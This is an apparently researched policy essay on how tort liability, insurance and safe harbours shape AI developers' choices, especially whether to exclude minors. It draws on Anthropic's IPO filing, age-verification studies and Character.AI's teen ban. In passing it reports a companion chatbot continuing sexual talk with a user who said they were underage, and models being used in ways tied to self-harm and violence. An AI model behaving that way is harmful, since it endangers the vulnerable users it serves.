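Yara AI's founder, Joe Braidwood, closed his therapy app in 2025 because he concluded that AI was too dangerous for people in crisis. He also cited the Illinois law. Fear of harm to users overlaps with fear of being sued over it, and the founder of a small company may not distinguish the two.

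### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must describe the risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore one of the few documents in which an AI developer has had a legal reason to describe its liability. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of over 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

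The length of the list of risks is weak evidence of how much Anthropic fears lawsuits. Lawyers include nearly everything because omitting a real risk may lead to a suit, while including an unlikely one does a company almost no harm. The details are more useful because they show which risks the company thinks its contracts don't cover.

Anthropic's clearest doubts are about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, sometimes for days, with access to a customer's files and accounts. An agent could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The company warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over such actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also said that nobody yet knows whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product,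 a service or something else, or when those actions bind the person who deployed it.

Doubts about whether courts will enforce liability caps weaken the idea that business customers are safer to serve. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $200,000 a year under a contract that caps liability at one year's fees, and an agent destroys records worth $30 million. With the cap, Anthropic owes at most $200,000. If a court finds gross negligence and sets the cap aside, Anthropic could owe the full $30 million. If the records belonged to hospital patients, the patients could also sue, because they never agreed to the cap.

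Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he rejected the idea of AI agents that "break loose", which suggests he would look for a responsible developer or user. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody could foresee. If courts decide that such users shouldn't be, developers will bear more of the cost, including when the users are business customers.

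The filing also discloses that people have used Anthropic's models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, despite its safeguards. Barring minors doesn't remove that risk, since adults also harm themselves.

Anthropic has enough money to pay ordinary injury claims, so it has a financial reason to avoid them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, which would pay about 26,000 awards of $5 million. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so it has other uses for that money. But on these figures it could still pay what courts awarded against it, except in a disaster.

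### Whether liability explains the focus on businesses

Anthropic has sold mainly to businesses from early on. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company had told investors it leads the enterprise market, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead over OpenAI largely to this choice. Anthropic first offered Claude to businesses in March 2023, about a year and a half before Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character Technologies. It therefore can't have been reacting to suits like hers, though it may have foreseen them.

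Revenue is a simpler explanation than legal risk for AI developers' interest in business customers. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, and press reports attributed about 70 percent of its revenue to consumers. That is about $11 a year for each of its 800 million weekly users. In October 2025 Anthropic said it had about 300,000 business customers, which provided about 80 percent of its revenue. Its sales were then running at close to $7 billion a year, so each business customer brought in roughly $19,000 a year on average. Even if each had 100 people using Claude, that would be about $190 a person.

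Liability could hardly explain a gap of that size. If OpenAI lost 100 suits a year at $5 million each, it would pay $500 million, or about 63 cents per weekly user. Abolishing tort law would then raise the value of the average consumer from about $11 to less than $12. A developer therefore has strong reasons to prefer businesses to the average consumer whether or not anyone can sue. Liability matters more for a small group of users who bring in little revenue and are much more likely to suffer injuries that lead to suits, so it explains age limits better than it explains a whole company's strategy.

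Computing costs also give developers a reason to favor business customers over consumers. When a developer is short of chips, free users take up capacity that paying companies could use. OpenAI closed Sora, its consumer video app, in 2026, and press reports linked the closure to computing costs and a new emphasis on coding and business customers. Sora had also attracted complaints about copyright and fake videos of real people, so legal risk may have made the decision easier. But OpenAI kept offering ChatGPT to consumers while families were suing the company over it.

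Fear of misuse explains a different kind of restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations that build or defend important systems. They included rich companies such as Apple and Microsoft, but also the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. Anthropic chose them for their ability to repair flaws before attackers found them, rather than for their ability to pay indemnities. This fits Gans's model of staged release.

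Liability and misuse still overlap, because victims of an attack might sue the developer whose model helped the attacker. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests show that it needs more work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company describes this as a competitive disadvantage.

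### Insurers' exclusions and who can still get cover

A business that injures someone usually expects its general liability insurance to pay. Most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm caused by a chatbot by default, which insurers call silent cover. Since 2025 many insurers have tried to end it.

Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms arising from generative AI, and a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applied to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit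 their AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one large claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused by one developer's mistake.

Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one model, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims and will almost never see more than 140. If they all depend on the same hidden flaw in the model, the insurer will see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other. Both cases average 100 claims a year, but the bad year in the second could bankrupt the insurer. Selling through businesses protects a developer from some claims, but it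 also makes the developer's failures harder to insure.

Insurance is newly available for companies that use AI. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began selling cover for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected, through the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a safety standard for AI agents, and insures companies that pass its audit. Google arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI cover to its cloud customers. A company that can document its tests and buys its AI from a large supplier can therefore often buy insurance.

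A start-up with an untested therapy app will find it much harder to get insurance. Its general policy may exclude AI, and a specialist insurer will want evidence that the start-up doesn't have. If developers began to require insurance from their customers, as the suppliers of implant materials did, these exclusions would shut such firms out even if no developer refused to serve them.

The largest developers can provide evidence to insurers but need more cover than insurers will sell. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. The full $300 million would pay 60 awards of $5 million. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially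 of the whole insurance industry. A developer in this position pays most of the cost of the injuries it causes, so it keeps its full incentive to prevent injuries when it could afford to pay the resulting claims.

### When insurers make developers safer

Insurance could also make developers less careful because the insurer pays for their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. In his paper on AI insurance, Trout asked when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. They can charge safer firms less, make firms pay the first part of each loss, inspect firms, refuse coverage and pay for safety research. But in other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and taught policyholders to tick boxes or hide information.

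In a hypothetical example, a developer with $1 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. It could halve that chance for $4 million a year. This would save the public an expected $5 million a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can lose only $1 billion, so it would save only an expected $500,000 a year and doesn't take the precaution.

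Suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $10 billion. An insurer that can check whether the developer has taken the precaution charges about $10 million a year without it and $5 million with it. The developer spends $4 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums, and the public is safer. An insurer that can't check charges $10 million either way, so the developer loses even the small reason it had before to take the precaution. Like Shavell's judgment-proof firms, the developer wouldn't buy this insurance by choice.

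Trout reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that insurers can add the most value where the people at risk aren't the firm's customers, and where losses are rare and enormous, because neither the market nor the firm's own judgement works well in those cases. They add much less for small accidents that injure a product's users, because customers already punish unsafe sellers. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be inspecting itself.

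Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company didn't fund his research. His proposal favours a specialised insurer over a broad, shallow insurance requirement, though the broad requirement would probably create more business for ordinary insurers.

His reasoning about users fits paying customers better than teenagers with free accounts, who cannot judge a chatbot's safety and have no payments to move to a competitor. An insurer could inspect the safeguards on their behalf. But making the developer turn teenagers away could be cheaper for the insurer, since refusing cover for a group of users is one of its simplest tools.

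### Safe harbours for developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, would check whether AI developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers that joined would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

Ball argues that AI changes too fast for an ordinary regulator and that several private bodies could compete to find better ways of checking safety. His proposal includes safeguards because these bodies might compete by being lenient. He would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models constantly. The protection from lawsuits would cover claims for physical injury and loss of property, but not claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes.

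The effect on users would depend on what counts as misuse. A man who uses a chatbot to plan a shooting clearly misuses it, so a certified developer would owe his victims nothing and would have less reason to screen its adult customers. A sixteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot about suicide is a harder case. OpenAI said Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, while his parents blame its design. If a law adopted OpenAI's view, the safe harbour would remove much of the legal cost of serving teenagers, but if it adopted the parents' view, developers would have as much reason for age gates as before. Developers would also still face claims from the states, the largest of which, against Meta and OpenAI, rest on the consumer protection statutes that Ball leaves in place.

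A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed having private organizations certify AI developers and giving certified developers a legal advantage in injury suits. The legislature didn't pass it that year.

The argument for keeping liability is that developers know about problems that certifiers don't. Suppose a certified developer discovers a new way to get around its safeguards that the certifier has never heard of, and a $2 million repair would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Without the safe harbour, the developer would make the repair to avoid the claims. With it, the developer keeps its certificate whether or not it makes the repair. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for expanding liability instead, with strict liability for some AI harms and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. Developers would then pay something in advance for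 catastrophes that would bankrupt them.

An opt-in safe harbour would offer the most to rich firms that face large claims. A judgment-proof start-up already escapes most of what it would owe, so it has little reason to submit to inspection. The safe harbour would then relax the pressure on developers that respond to lawsuits and leave out those that don't. This weakens an argument Ball could make, that liability works only on firms that can pay, while a certificate can require care from any firm that wants one.

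Without a compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries, people attacked by a user of a certified developer's AI could sue only that user, who usually has no money. A tax on AI subscriptions could pay for such a fund, but free users would contribute nothing.

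## What happens to users who are shut out

When a company turns people away, some give up, some get in anyway and some go to another seller. The effect on them depends mostly on where they go next, though the company's legal costs depend on the users it still has. The best measurements of what people do when they are turned away come from pornography sites, because many American states now require these sites to check visitors' ages and one large operator has left most of those states.

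### Pornography sites that left whole states

Louisiana's law, which took effect in January 2023, lets people sue a pornography site for damages if it fails to check ages and a minor gets in. Utah passed a similar law a few months later and left enforcement entirely to private suits. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where residents could prove their age with the state's digital driving licence. It blocked everyone in Utah, where it had no comparable system. The threat of lawsuits was much the same in both states, so the cost of checking ages probably explains why Pornhub treated them differently. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, has since blocked its sites in over twenty states, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). Several of the later laws rely on state attorneys general and fines, so private suits can't explain every block.

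*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in each state that had an age-verification law with those in a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such laws whose earlier searches had followed the same pattern. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, searches for a large site that ignored the laws had risen by 48.1 percent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6 percent. The results held under many other reasonable assumptions.

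The rise doesn't cancel out the fall, because the two sites may have started at different sizes. Suppose people searched for the complying site 100 times and its rival 60 times before the law. The first would lose 51 searches and the second would gain 29, so about 57 percent of the lost searches would have moved. If the rival did the same harm per visit, total harm would fall. If it did more than about 1.75 times as much, total harm would rise. In general, shutting people out reduces harm only if

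d × r < 1

where d is the share of excluded users who move to a substitute and r is the substitute's risk relative to the original.

Google's data doesn't distinguish minors from adults, who probably make most of these searches. The data may also overstate the fall, since someone using a VPN can appear to be searching from another state. But Lang and colleagues found that searches for the sites closely tracked visits to them, and they think overall consumption probably fell. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, argues that such laws may obstruct adults more than minors, who are good at using VPNs. His argument is plausible but can't be tested with search data.

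### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia enforces its ban on social media accounts for under-16s with fines of up to A$49.5 million, not injury suits, but the ban is the largest test so far of shutting teenagers out of services they already use. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the ban began in December 2025 with those they gave about three months later.

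| What the children reported | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Had used Pinterest, which the rule doesn't cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |

About 13 percent of the children had an account before the rule but not after it. Roughly three-quarters of them kept using the platforms without one. Platforms attach most of their protections for teenagers to accounts, so some of these children may now see less suitable material than before.

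Most of the others kept their accounts. Half of the children who still had one said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN. Unlike Pornhub's visitors, few Australian children faced a block they needed to get around.

The children didn't report using AI chatbots significantly more often. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) also found no sign that chatbots had replaced social media. Depending on their age, 23 to 40 percent of the adolescents surveyed said they spent less time with AI companions than before, and 8 to 12 percent said they spent more. The researchers also compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it and found no clear effect on social media use. But fewer than 100 participants were close enough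 to 16 for the main comparison, so it could have missed even a large effect.

Among children who had used social media, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23 to 33 percent. Some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem, and some children may have stopped mentioning a service they weren't supposed to have. A similar change would weaken parental controls on chatbots, which depend on parents knowing that their child uses one.

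It would also make surveys of parents unreliable. AEI's *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working* describes a survey of 898 parents in which the share who said their children had accounts fell from just under half to 31.3 percent. Children surveyed directly reported a smaller fall, though the parents' survey took place earlier and covered children aged 8 to 15.

### Where Character.AI's teenagers went

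Nobody appears to have published a count of where Character.AI's teenage users went after it closed open-ended chat to them in November 2025. Some probably kept using it. A Pew Research Center survey shortly before the ban found that 9 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17, or about 1.9 million people, used Character.AI. The company's own figures implied about 2 million minors worldwide, so it was probably counting many minors as adults, unless many of the Americans used the app only occasionally. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes how easily minors could sign up with a false age and reports anecdotal evidence that they still got in.

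In the same Pew survey, 3 percent of teenagers said they used Claude, although its consumer service is closed to under-18s. Some of them may have used it legitimately through a school.

Other users had plenty of alternatives. *What Parents Can See* (2026) searched teenagers' and parents' forums on Reddit for posts that mentioned any of more than a dozen AI services, including Janitor AI, SpicyChat and Candy AI, which are known for sexual role-play. The researchers chose which services to search for, so the list doesn't show how many teenagers use them. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media said his organisation rated all the popular companion platforms he listed, including Character.AI, as unacceptable for under-18s.

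The ban's effect on safety depends on what share of teenagers moved to other services and how risky those services are, and nobody has measured either. If half of them moved and the rest stopped using chatbots, injuries would have risen by half if the new services were three times as risky as Character.AI's filtered teenage version, but fallen by five-sixths if the teenagers moved to a general assistant with a third of the risk.

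There is even less evidence about openly downloadable models. A teenager with a good computer can run one at home, and nobody can add an age check to a file that people have already copied. Probably few teenagers do this, because the apps are much easier to use, but that is a guess.

Some teenagers felt the loss of companion chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses users' own accounts of relying on them. Some people who had used the chatbots to cope with hard times experienced age limits as losing that support, and they wanted time to adjust and something to replace it. Character.AI gave its teenage users four weeks' notice. Some users wanted a balance between safety and access, and one recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material.

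Adults also grieve when they lose AI companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. She lost him because of new regulations, not lawsuits.

A ban on companions takes away much less than a ban on all chatbots would. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) cites the Pew survey taken shortly before Character.AI's ban, in which American teenagers' most common uses of AI were looking for information (57 percent) and schoolwork (54 percent). Companionship made up a small share.

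### What age checks cost adults

Age checks also shut out people the company wants to serve. An adult whom software mistakes for a minor can often correct the error with a selfie, but a 19-year-old may need an identity document, because software can't reliably tell a 19-year-old's face from a 17-year-old's.

Millions of American adults have no current driving licence. As of January 2026, 25 states had age-verification laws, and 16 of them explicitly required a government-issued identity document, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). These laws mostly cover pornography, but a chatbot developer that used the same kind of check would exclude the same people. Identity documents are also a poor way to tell a 13-year-old from a 12-year-old, since few children of either age carry one.

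Other adults have identification but won't show it. Cranor (2026) presented an experiment in which 881 people decided whether to go through an age check to reach R-rated romantic stories or videos. The type of check affected how many went ahead, but promises about how the company would handle their data did not. Most participants came from Reddit ads, so the rates may not apply to chatbot users. Still, the result suggests that a developer would keep more adult users by choosing a less intrusive check than by writing a better privacy notice.

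Privacy probably matters more for chatbots than for romantic fiction. Australia's rules for search engines treat anyone who isn't logged in as a minor by default, and Michael West Media's *Age verified search* warns that linking identities to searches could expose people who look up abortion, addiction treatment or domestic violence. A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more than a search does. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might not ask a chatbot for help if she had to upload her passport first. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how many people stop asking chatbots sensitive questions when they have to identify themselves.

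Age checks can turn away adults who lack identity documents, yet a child can easily get around them with an adult's help. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that no method stops an adult from setting up an account or device and then letting a child use it. If the service stores the result, one check by an older cousin can give a fifteen-year-old access to the adult version for years.

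### Would liability shut minors out of AI?

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. It would also have let a harmed child sue for damages. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He added that adolescents had to learn how to use AI safely. On the same day he signed SB 243, which requires suicide-prevention protocols and reminders to take breaks.

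His argument is strongest on the wording of the standard. If a developer has 1 million users who are minors, each holds 200 conversations a year, and its chatbot mishandles one conversation in ten million, it should expect 20 failures a year. Under negligence, it might owe nothing for them if it had taken reasonable care. Under a literal reading of the bill, it couldn't offer the chatbot to minors at all, because it could foresee the failures. No developer can promise that a language model will never fail. A court might have read the bill less literally, but a cautious developer would hardly have wanted to risk being sued to find out.

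The technology industry made a similar argument out of self-interest. CCIA (2025), a trade association, led a coalition that asked for the veto and complained of vague definitions and unreasonable standards for what companies should know. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, favours holding companies accountable for harm to users of any age. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, it agreed that the bill could have unjustly limited children's free expression and preferred a separate teenage version to a ban. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposed blanket bans and recommended parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

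The bill's supporters thought that minors should be shut out of unsafe products. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says that the bill, which the organisation sponsored, would have made companies meet basic safety requirements before offering companions to minors. On this view, the maker of a chatbot, like the maker of a medicine or a car seat, should have to show that it is safe for children before selling it for them. Some companions have given supporters reason for concern. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language.

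When Character.AI announced its ban, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families suing the company, said he had never before seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, said the age checks would be meaningless unless the company explained how they worked.

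The two sides disagree mainly about whether strict rules would lead developers to make a safer product or to refuse minors. So far developers have done both. Character.AI refused minors, while OpenAI kept serving them but removed the features that resemble companionship. That suggests the bill could have ended companion apps for teenagers without ending their access to general assistants, which would have suited its supporters. But in October 2026 Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, rated ChatGPT for Teens, the most prominent restricted version, an unacceptable risk. A court applying a similar standard might have agreed, so Newsom's fear that minors would lose access to general assistants too was reasonable.

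The case for exclusion is therefore much stronger for some products than for others. It is strong when the danger comes from the feature people use the product for, when young users can't judge the risk, and when most of them would move to something safer. An app that plays a devoted girlfriend probably meets the first two conditions, but nobody knows whether its young users would move to something safer. A chatbot that explains algebra doesn't meet the first, so its developer could reduce the danger without shutting anyone out. New York's law on companion chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, will give better evidence. If general assistants shut out teenagers in New York but not elsewhere, Newsom's prediction will have come true in another state.

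### Who keeps access

If consumer services shrank, the economic models suggest that adults, paying customers, employees of large firms and residents of states with lighter rules would lose the least. The evidence for each group is uneven.

| Group | What has happened | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Character.AI ended open-ended chat only for minors | Adults will keep an equally useful product where developers have to guess ages |
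| Residents of some states | Pornhub left over twenty states, and the therapy app Ash left Illinois | Injury suits alone would make a large AI developer leave a state |
| Paying customers | Character.AI's ban covered teenagers who paid as well as those who didn't | Developers would drop free users first |
| Employees of large firms | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, because of misuse | Liability would leave workers with tools that consumers can't get |

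Character.AI's ban on users under 18 affected a larger share of teenagers from poorer families. Pew found that 14 percent of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 a year used the app, compared with 7 percent in richer households, whereas ChatGPT was more popular among richer teenagers. Whether losing access to Character.AI was good for these teenagers depends on whether the app was helping or harming them. Schools can also buy AI that their students couldn't sign up for themselves, and richer schools can presumably do so more easily, though nobody seems to have studied this.

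Where users live could matter more as states pass their own chatbot laws. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose. Suppose a small developer earns $11 a year from each user, one resident in a hundred uses its app, and each state's rules would cost it $1 million a year. It would need about 91,000 users in a state to cover that cost, which means a population of about 9 million. Only 11 states are that large, so it would leave the other 39. A developer with ten times as many users per resident could cover the cost in any state with more than about 900,000 people, which is nearly all of them. Different rules in each state would therefore cause people in small states to lose smaller services before large ones.

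Public Knowledge argues that OpenAI can treat an occasional wrongful-death suit as a nuisance, but the same suit could ruin a small team that gives its model away, so such teams might stop releasing models. That would hurt people who can't afford a subscription or who live where the large developers don't sell. It would also remove some of the least careful alternatives that teenagers might otherwise turn to.

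The prediction about employees has the least support. Businesses get products with fewer restrictions, but the large developers have kept selling general chatbots to adult consumers while families sued them. Where workers have better AI than the public, price and the risk of misuse explain most of the difference. Minors who use companion apps are still the people most likely to lose access because of lawsuits, and some of them may find no substitute, like the children who missed their vaccinations in the 1980s.
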